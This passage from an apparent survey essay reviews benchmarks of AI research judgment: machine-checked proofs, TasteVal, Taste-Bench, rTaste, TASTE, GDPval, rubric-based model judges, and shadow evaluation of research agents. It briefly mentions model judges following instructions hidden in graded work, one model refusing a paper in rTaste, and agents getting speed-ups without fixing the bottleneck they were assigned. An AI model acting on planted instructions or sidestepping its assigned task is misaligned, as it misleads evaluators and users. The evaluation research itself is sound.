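Benchmark designers therefore have a practical reason to prefer decisions with quick results, but those decisions may be easier. On Taste-Bench, Pan and colleagues' set of two-way choices, models averaged 62.3% accuracy when the deciding fact was already visible and 21.0% when it emerged only after more work. Random guessing would score 25%.

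### Mathematics as a counterexample

In research mathematics, finding the approach is often much of the difficulty, yet a computer can grade the result exactly. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a fast method for calculating the determinant of a large table. Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

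The statement of the conjecture does not show how to prove it. A well-known research programme, geometric complexity theory, had targeted a closely related question, which the new result also settles. Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that neither proof uses that programme. Both seem to rely on a difficult form of compression followed by diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list.

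Both proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that kernels exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This kind of grading works even for proofs far too long for a person to read. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another famous conjecture, takes up about 17 million lines of Lean code.

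Lean checks the statement in the formal files, but a person still has to confirm that it means the same as the conjecture. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction. A mismatch would be an outcome validity problem, like a test that checks the wrong behaviour. Comparing the statement with the conjecture is usually much easier than checking the proof by hand, which is far longer.

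Most of the argument against scoring the choice of approach therefore fails for machine-checked proofs. The specification is exact but leaves the method open, and the grader needs no checkpoints. An approach that cannot lead to a proof cannot pass by luck. A valid proof shows that the chosen approach worked, so nobody has to know what the rejected approaches would have produced. This evidence is available as soon as the checker finishes.

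The checker's verdict doesn't measure how good the approach was. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed to calculate the permanent of an n-by-n table grows at least roughly as fast as exp((log n)^(4/3)), while OpenAI's has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Anthropic's result is stronger, but both are enough to prove the conjecture and would get the same pass.

It takes longer to establish whether an approach contains ideas that other mathematicians can use. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important conjecture about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. That proof came with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) records in *Podcast about the Topic* that a day later people appeared to have understood hardly any of the 372 proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, working with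 other specialists, needed several weeks of study before she could present what she saw as the main innovation in the Unique Games proof.

The number of attempts matters in mathematics too. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Going against the expected direction looks like good judgment, but the essay *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that the result might owe a lot to searching across many open Erdős problems until it solved one. The essay also reports that a skilled mathematician got a publicly available model to reproduce the result. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 300 open problems, it will solve about three. Somebody who hears only about those three could easily overestimate the model's judgment.

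Success can be good evidence that an agent chose a good approach when the result is easy to check and hard to reach in any other way. A proof of VP ≠ VNP meets both conditions unusually well, because specialists had worked on the problem for decades without finding a proof to copy or an easy route to one. A speed-up in vLLM is weaker evidence, because agents often achieved one without working on the bottleneck they were told to fix.

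A failure is much harder to interpret, even in mathematics. Lean can identify the step where a proof breaks down, but it can't determine whether a better mathematician could repair the proof or whether the whole idea is hopeless. The lack of a proof from geometric complexity theory doesn't show that choosing it was a mistake. For a solved problem, an evaluator can give the agent the known approach and see whether it then succeeds. That test isn't possible for an open problem, because nobody knows the right approach yet.

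## Tests built to isolate the choice of approach

An evaluator who doesn't know the best approach to a problem can still test how well a model chooses one. Three benchmarks from autumn 2026 do this by separating the choice from the rest of the work. In TasteVal, the tested model decides which experiments to run, and the same coding agent runs them for every model. Taste-Bench shows a model the record of an earlier run up to a point where the agent could go in two directions, and the model has to pick the one that turned out better. In rTaste, a model proposes and ranks its own experiments, and other models then attempt all of them, including the lowest-ranked.

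### TasteVal separates the researcher from the coder

Jaffe and Sherburn divide each run between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes experiments and interprets their results, but it may not write or run the code for them. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment on a single H100 processor and reports the measurements without drawing conclusions.

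The real tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar example. The Researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, for a small language model whose design is fixed. The score measures how well the trained model predicts new text, and every language counts equally. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of unfiltered text, as a baseline for later experiments. The pool holds only about 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the Zulu documents would have to repeat more than four times to fill that share. The Coder assembles the text, trains the model and reports a result for each language. The Researcher then decides whether to repeat Zulu less, remove spam or try something else.

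Two more models enforce this division of labour. One rejects experiment descriptions that dictate code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports in which the Coder gives advice or reveals the test score.

The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data, predicting human preferences and defending models against adversarial prompts. Each run gets 40 GPU hours, counted only while the GPU is working, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budget, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

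The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model needed:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

Both numbers refer to the same score, the lower of the two final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a final score and a model first reached that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If another model used all 40 hours and ended at a score that the expert had reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of these multipliers over six runs per task, then over the tasks.

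An evaluator learns little from comparing a very weak model with an expert, because every model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier on that task. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5. They convert the results into expert units using models close enough to two of these references to be compared with both.

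| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |

Only Opus 5.5 clearly beat the experts, since no other model in the table has an interval entirely above 1 (its interval is 1.15 to 4.37). The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. They also don't include uncertainty in the experts' baseline, which a different group could have set noticeably higher or lower, given an average of three experts per task.

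### Why efficiency and final scores grew at different rates

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Over the whole period, the ratio of the final score to the expert's score in the same runs doubled only every 14.6 months.

Diminishing returns can produce a gap like this. Suppose an expert's score is 0.8 after 10 GPU hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, so that each doubling of compute adds 0.1. A model that makes the same progress in half the time reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 10% higher than the expert's. A model with a multiplier of 4 would finish at 1.2, and one with 8 at 1.3. If the multiplier doubled every three months, the final score would take 30 months to go from 1 to 2.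 The actual results look similar. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose 2.7-fold and the final score rose 13%.

The multiplier is useful to a company whose research is limited by computing, because a multiplier of 2 means the same result in half the time. But the final score is more relevant to somebody who wants the best possible result in 40 hours. The multiplier can also hide differences between top models, because it doesn't measure how far a model exceeds its reference's best score.

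Whether progress sped up in December 2025 also depends on the measure. Before then, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, almost the same rate as the final score. The strongest sign of a change in the final scores fell on the same date, but it could be chance (p = 0.12), so their growth may have sped up slightly without the test detecting it.

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues use to forecast AI progress. One of the model's inputs is how much a system's general capability must rise for its research taste to double. Kokotajlo had assumed about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, while the estimate from TasteVal is 4.6. With the new figure, the share of simulations with a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner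 than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that it also holds for research on far more than one processor, and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure improve just as fast. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also supported the benchmark's design, so the benchmark isn't a fully independent check on their model.

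### What a fixed coder leaves in the score

Splitting the work could handicap a model, because the Researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 with the split, so there was no sign of a handicap. But the Coder in the split was also Opus 4.8, so this comparison can't show how well the split works for a model that codes much better or worse than the Coder.

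The Researcher also has to explain each experiment precisely, which is a separate skill. Human experts had an average of 5.6 experiment descriptions rejected per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three quarters of the experts' rejections were for missing details. Rejections used no GPU time, so they probably disadvantaged the experts little.

The run records show differences in judgment that the multiplier doesn't capture. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied when they changed nothing, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could more easily treat a chance improvement as a real one.

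TasteVal also gives the Researcher a reliable score after each experiment, which real research often lacks. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see the scores.

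TasteVal's tasks mostly reward picking and adapting known techniques. A model judge labelled the originality of the methods in 540 official submissions from 18 models, and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human submissions had no new components either. TasteVal also gives every Researcher the problem to work on, so it doesn't measure the ability to find a problem worth solving.

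### Taste-Bench uses forks from recorded runs

Pan and colleagues test single decisions instead of whole runs. In one of their recorded tasks, the agent had to repair a small language model whose table of word representations had been damaged, raising its prediction error from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent noticed that the numbers in the table were unusually small. It could then retrain the table on ordinary text and leave the rest of the model alone, or multiply the whole table by various factors and keep the best version. In one recorded run, the agent retrained the table and reached an error of 7.38, and in another it tried multiplying and reached 10.15.

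Such a point is called a fork. The tested model reads the task, the record up to the fork and a neutral description of both directions, then picks one direction. It doesn't see anything that happened later. The direction whose recorded outcome was better counts as the right answer, a method known as hindsight labelling.

The 502 forks come from two kinds of record:

- **Parallel runs.** Two attempts at the same task go different ways, and one succeeds while the other fails or scores worse. The repair above is one of these.
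- **Detours.** A single agent takes one direction, runs into an observed failure, switches to another direction and finishes the task. The direction it abandoned counts as wrong.

A language model proposed 4,657 forks, and 1,809 of them met its own rules for a valid question. Four other models then judged these questions. Pan and colleagues discarded a question as trivial if all four judges could pick the right direction from the wording of the two options alone, which left 729. They kept only the 502 questions whose labels all four judges also agreed with after reading the complete record. Runs on SWE-Bench Pro supplied 390 of these, and runs on AI research tasks supplied the other 112.

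Models often favour whichever option comes first, so each question appears twice, with the options in opposite orders. A model gets credit only if it is right both times. A model that always picks the first option therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average (1/2 × 1/2).

GPT-5.6 Sol did best of 14 models, with 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 59.5%. Scores depended heavily on when the evidence that settles the question appears:

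| When the deciding evidence appears | Questions | Average score of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is visible before the fork | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints before the fork are enough together | 219 | 42.9% |
| The first observation after the fork settles it | 56 | 31.5% |
| It takes more work after the fork | 69 | 21.0% |

GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into these levels after seeing the right answers, and it was also one of the tested models. So the levels may partly reflect which answers a language model can easily justify.

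The 25% chance level makes the scores look better than they are, because it applies only to a model that guesses independently each time. A model with firm but uninformed preferences would choose the same direction in both orders and be right half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same direction in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions. A model that was equally consistent but had no knowledge would score about 45%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are roughly 15 points above chance rather than 35.

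On the 69 questions in the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 21.7%. Unless it was far less consistent there, it usually preferred the losing direction. The way Pan and colleagues chose the questions helps to explain this. In a detour, the losing direction is one that an agent chose to try first. The filter for trivial questions also removes many cases where the obvious choice is right. Among the parallel coding runs, the four judges identified the better direction from the wording alone in 76% to 86% of the proposed questions, but in only 35% to 64% of those that Pan and colleagues kept. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models on decisions that are easy to get wrong, and a score of 59.7% doesn't mean that a model chooses wrongly 40% of the time in ordinary work.

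Pan and colleagues also compared Taste-Bench with SWE-bench Verified to see whether it measures something other than the ability to finish coding tasks. Across 11 models, the two benchmarks had a moderate correlation of 0.63, but the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so they could be almost unrelated or strongly related.

### Can one recorded outcome identify the better choice?

Pan and colleagues define the better direction as the one with the higher expected outcome, but they label it from a single result per branch. The weaker direction can therefore be labelled better by chance, especially when the two are close. If the directions succeed 55% and 45% of the time, the weaker one will be labelled better in 40% of the pairs where only one run succeeds. A model that always chose the better direction would match only 60% of those labels.

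The judges' check on the labels doesn't solve this problem. The judges saw each branch's score and whether it had passed, and had to say which option produced the better outcome. Their agreement confirms what happened in the two runs, but another pair of runs might have gone the other way.

A human review is more informative. Two reviewers each looked at 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had rejected, and were allowed to answer that the choice didn't explain the difference in outcome. They stated a clear preference in 172 of 200 judgments, and 170 of those preferences matched the label. But they too had just read how each branch ended, which can make the winning choice look wiser than it was.

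The labels are most convincing where the choice leads directly to the result, as in the repair of the damaged table, and weaker where success depends on a hidden test. In one question from the chat program Element, an agent has to pass on a server's login settings. It can copy the five required fields or pass on the whole block. Copying passed because the hidden test accepts only those five, and the block holds two extra fields. Most Taste-Bench questions come from SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI judged about 30% of that benchmark's public tasks to be broken, so some labels may reward a good guess about the test.

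In a detour, the two directions don't get an equal chance, because the agent has learned from the failure of the first by the time it tries the second.

Running each branch again from the fork would show how reliable the labels are, but ten runs per direction would mean about 10,000 runs for the whole benchmark. A training experiment by Pan and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. They trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B to imitate the reasoning of a copy that had been told the right answers. Its score on coding questions from tasks it hadn't trained on rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

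The trained model then advised an untrained copy on 41 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. For each fork found in earlier runs of a task, the copy received a note describing the situation, the direction to take and the one to avoid. Its success rate rose from 14.6% without advice to 33.7%, close to the 39.0% it reached with notes that always followed the labels. The size of the gain from following the labels in new runs suggests that they are not mostly noise.

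This doesn't prove that the model learned general taste, because the notes also warned the agent where earlier attempts at the same task had gone wrong, and some may have revealed what the hidden tests require. Pan and colleagues didn't try notes written by the model before its training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better judgment and how much from the warnings.

### rTaste runs every proposal

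TasteVal and Taste-Bench both supply the problem, while *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) also leaves the choice of question to the model. Kanke gave six models seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, recent enough that few follow-up studies existed to copy. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of several copies, and proposed five small experiments each time.

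For each of its five experiments, the model had to name one number the experiment would produce and set a threshold for it. In a study of decoding errors, for example, the threshold might be a difference of 5 percentage points. The model then estimated the probability of passing each threshold and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. After that, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol ran the experiments, with at most 45 minutes on one machine for each. A rerun on a fresh machine determined whether the result had passed the threshold.

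Running every experiment matters because a laboratory normally drops the ideas it ranks last and never learns whether they were better. One model refused one paper when working alone, which left 415 experiments. The executors completed 412 of them. Three model auditors then judged an experiment sound if it followed its plan and gave valid evidence, and valuable if they rated it at least 2 out of 3. Two other judges searched the literature to decide whether each experiment was new.

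Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models often had the same idea. For one paper, all four larger models, whether working alone or in teams, first wrote down the same check of a correctness argument.

There is only weak evidence that the models could tell their better ideas from their worse ones. The experiment a model ranked highest was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written down first worked almost as well. The ranking beat that rule by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

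This doesn't show that the models lack judgment, because a model that writes its best idea first has in effect already ranked it. But the order of writing may not reflect quality, since the experiment written first appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, and the fifth only 35%. With only seven papers, the study could also easily have missed a modest benefit from ranking.

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The models scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by forecasting the other papers' pass rate for every experiment. But a fresh copy of the same model, which read only the paper and the five plans, did about as well, so the proposing model's search of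 the literature and code did not measurably improve its forecasts.

A good experiment can still miss its threshold. Four proposals tested whether a model's own errors harm its output more than random errors do, and the reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three had a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the idea they tested.

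The main limitation is that models supplied all the verdicts. In a small test, Kanke had another model plant a defect in each of ten finished experiments. The auditors caught eight of the defects and raised no false alarms on the originals, but on the real experiments they often disagreed about whether the work had followed its plan. Two of the three auditors were also among the models under test and carried out the experiments. They saw the results before judging and tended to prefer experiments that had passed their threshold.

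Having all the models share two executors didn't remove the effect of execution either. The auditors judged 18% of the experiments carried out by Opus 5.5 unsound, compared with 3% of those carried out by GPT-6.1 Sol. The executors alternated between papers, so every model had its ideas tested by both, but an individual idea could still fail because of which executor tested it.

### Scoring choices against expert preferences

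In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the tested model reads two proposals for AI safety studies and must pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred, without anyone carrying out the studies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart, and the final benchmark has 92 pairs.

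Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models scored within the range of chance, which is 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferences 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they made this estimate by comparing separate scores from researchers who hadn't talked to the person whose preference sets the answer. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

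The gap between 60% and 77% compares unaided models with researchers who had talked to a colleague and corrected each other's mistakes, on pairs chosen because one researcher had found the difference clear. Before the discussions, agreement across the wider set of proposals from the same prompt was only 53%. It reached 68% when the researchers had talked to a colleague and felt strongly confident, and choosing pairs with a large difference in score raised it further.

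About 23% of disagreements in the discussions came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Carrying out the research could settle many of those. Another 21% were about how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility, which no experiment can settle. Expert preferences can therefore reflect how these criteria are weighed, a part of research judgment that TasteVal's scores leave out.

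Experts can also prefer the wrong proposal, and a model then gets credit for making the same mistake. Kanke describes a study by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI's advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of expert opinions, labelling 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference papers with the reviewers' soundness scores. *TastyBench* (2025) uses the speed at which papers gain citations instead of expert opinions, but its developers suspect that citation speed is a flawed substitute for research quality.

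### What each design holds fixed

| Benchmark | Fixed in advance | Chosen by the tested model | Who carries out the choice | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Problem and metric | Every experiment | The same coding agent each time | Measured results |
| Taste-Bench | Problem and two options | One option | Agents in earlier runs | Recorded outcomes |
| rTaste | A paper to start from | Question, experiments and ranking | One of two executors | Verdicts of model auditors |
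| TASTE | Two proposals | One proposal | Nobody | Researchers' preferences |

The more of the task a test fixes, the easier its result is to interpret, but the less of the choice it measures. In Taste-Bench, a model never has to think of an option, which may be the hardest part of choosing an approach. In TasteVal, the model has to come up with every experiment but can learn from each result, so its score combines foresight with the ability to change course. rTaste leaves the most to the model, but the score depends on whether the auditors can recognise a worthwhile experiment.

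The benchmarks rank models differently. Claude Opus 5 had more than twice the compute multiplier of GPT-5.6 Sol on TasteVal (1.29 against 0.59), but GPT-5.6 Sol was four points ahead on Taste-Bench, and both were near chance on TASTE. Noise or differences in settings may explain some of this, and Opus 5 was slightly ahead on Taste-Bench's research questions alone. It would still be risky to take a high score on one of these benchmarks as evidence of good taste in general.

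The effect of extra reasoning also varied by test. Raising Opus 5 from low to maximum effort increased its TasteVal multiplier from 0.58 to 1.29, and Fable 5 went from 48% to 60% on TASTE. On Taste-Bench, changing GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort made almost no difference. One possible reason is that a TasteVal Researcher can use the extra thought to plan an experiment and learn from its result, while a model at a recorded fork can't collect the missing evidence.

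In rTaste the models were told that every experiment would run, so a careless ranking carried no penalty. Kanke proposes a follow-up in which an agent divides a fixed research budget among its own ideas and can reallocate it after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget, and their results would provide the human baseline that rTaste lacks.

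## Expert and model grading of open-ended work

The scores in rTaste depended on what its model auditors thought of each experiment. Scoring much professional work also requires judgment, because a legal memo, a stage plan or a research paper has no answer key. The score then depends on who the judges are, what criteria they apply, whether they know who did the work, and how often another judge would agree with them.

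### Experts who compare unlabelled work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In one, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. Some details, such as which singers use in-ear monitors, are right or wrong, but many different drawings would be acceptable.

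For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts from the relevant occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. The score is the share of comparisons in which they found the model's work at least as good as a human professional's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, scored 47.6%. Ranking lets graders consider qualities that nobody listed in advance, such as style and relevance, but it combines them all into one judgment. The win rates alone therefore don't show that Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy.

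Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but the blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who disliked AI-written work could sometimes have recognised it.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average. If graders did each comparison separately, testing one model would take about 2,000 hours of expert time, or roughly a year of one person's work.

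Experts who graded the same work agreed with each other 71% of the time. If ties are rare, graders choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time, so one expert's verdict is weak evidence. Averaging over many graders removes much of this noise, but not a preference that most of them share, such as one for attractive formatting.

Expert grading also doesn't guarantee that a task tests whether an agent can choose an approach. GDPval's requests give the agent the full context, while in real work people often have to find out what the task is. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

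### The same tasks with models as judges

OpenAI also trained a model to compare deliverables as its experts did. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts and the 50% expected from chance. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, uses only model judges. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) compares two models' anonymous submissions in random order and picks the better one. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that an earlier version used only Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis uses the results to calculate Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a competitor's rating depends on whom it beats. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's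 rating is fixed at 1600.

In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 1866. The next two models, at 1857 and 1856, were well within its 26-point margin of error. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by 266 points wins about 82% of their comparisons.

GDPval's 47.6% comes from comparing a model with human professionals. GDPval-AA uses the same 220 tasks but compares models only with each other, so a rating of 1866 doesn't show whether a professional would have done better.

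A model judge can also compare a model's work with a human's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, does this with GDPval's tasks. Three small judge models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than GDPval's experts did, but they may have agreed because they share the same preferences.

### Breaking the judgment into criteria

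A rubric replaces one overall verdict with many small ones. In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, each task has 44 to 90 yes-or-no criteria, and three models judge every criterion. Lawyers told the company Harvey that invented facts strongly affected which of two thorough answers they preferred. Artificial Analysis therefore gives a task zero if the deliverable contains a serious invented fact, however many criteria it meets.

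A judge needs the source documents to catch an invented fact. Harvey LAB-AA has a separate check that compares each deliverable with the case files. In AA-Briefcase, a business benchmark from the same firm, the rubric judges are given only the submission, so they can check whether a citation is present and specific but not whether the source supports it.

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that writing a rubric for the specific task improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else. Several recent benchmarks have measured how closely the two agree when such rubrics are used. *ShellBench* (2026) covers everyday agent tasks, *SecRespond* (2026) covers responses to cyberattacks, and *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) scores run records for the values that an agent's actions reflect. *LexRubric* (2026) uses written legal answers rather than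 agents' work.

| Benchmark | Human graders | Agreement with the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent-ValueBench* | Three psychologists | 92% of rubric items |
| *ShellBench* | Annotators | 90% of criteria, kappa 0.75 |
| *LexRubric* | Three legal experts | 79% of criteria, kappa 0.59 |
| *SecRespond* | One security expert | Correlation of 0.96 between scores |

These percentages should be compared with what a careless judge would get. In *ShellBench*, people reached a consensus on 278 criteria and passed 202 of them, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 73% of the time. Kappa corrects for this kind of agreement. The actual judge made errors in both directions, passing 12 of the 76 criteria that people failed (16%) and failing 16 of the 202 that they passed (8%).

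If a judge wrongly fails 8% of the criteria an agent meets, a partial score falls only slightly, but an all-or-nothing score can fall a lot. For example, an agent that meets all 20 of a task's criteria would get a perfect result only 19% of the time if the judge's errors were independent. The sampling method in *ShellBench* may have distorted the exact rates, and errors probably cluster, but evaluators who report whole-task results should still measure agreement on whole tasks.

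Model judges also have systematic biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises research showing that they can favour an answer because of its position and prefer text that is familiar or that they wrote themselves. *SoK* adds that they tend to favour long answers, change their verdicts between runs and follow instructions hidden in the work they are grading. In *Agent-ValueBench*, the judge and people disagreed most often by the judge giving full credit where people gave half.

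Evaluators can reduce some of these biases. Presenting responses in random order keeps a judge's preference for the first answer from helping any one model. Artificial Analysis instructs its judges of legal work to ignore any text addressed to them. Both *SecRespond* and Harvey LAB-AA use judges from three developers and report little self-preference.

Using a panel of model judges doesn't remove a bias they all share, so agreement between judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote rubrics to make them clearer, without using any human grades. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with humans.

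### Research graded by the people who had already done it

Rubrics work best when someone can list what a good answer contains, which is hard for a research question that nobody has answered publicly. Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation, in which an agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

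The team chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference:

- The Personas paper concerns the personalities that language models display. Its question was whether researchers can break these down into separate traits, then measure and adjust each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
- The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to design a detector that warns when such a model has become much less accurate on new data, without knowing the right answers for that data.

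The questions contained no hints about promising methods. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in a harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, graphics processors and access to the web. It could also get reviews of its drafts from a separate copy of the model and three outside AI tools. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing.

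| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to five weaknesses in what came next:

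- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings.
- They didn't respond creatively to criticism. When the AI reviewers found fundamental flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
- They didn't abandon failing projects. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, then spent its remaining days arguing that no good detector of the intended kind could exist.
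- They managed time and money badly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half their model credit unspent.
- They forgot instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The agents were good at execution and at finding a first idea, but poor at deciding when the evidence was too weak and when to start again. This was clear from the graders' comments and the run records, but not from the overall scores.

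To check whether the harness had caused the poor result, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it produced nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Both models are now well behind the best available, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

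### Could the graders' biases explain the rejections?

The graders were coauthors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered each question with their own method. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

These biases could have lowered the scores, but they probably didn't decide the outcome. The page limit isn't a matter of taste, and the main objection to the TabPFN paper was the logical one that a few failed attempts don't prove a detector impossible. The agent's own AI reviewer, which had no rival method to defend, made the same criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, these internal reviews never recommended acceptance.

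The AI reviewers provide only limited support, however. They mostly returned a "weak reject" where the human graders were harsher, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the internal reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

A more serious gap is that no person attempted the questions under the same conditions. The original researchers had months and far more computing power. The agents fell short of a conference standard, but a good researcher with six days might have too. Adding human attempts would give the scores a baseline, and hiding which papers came from people would make the grading fairer.

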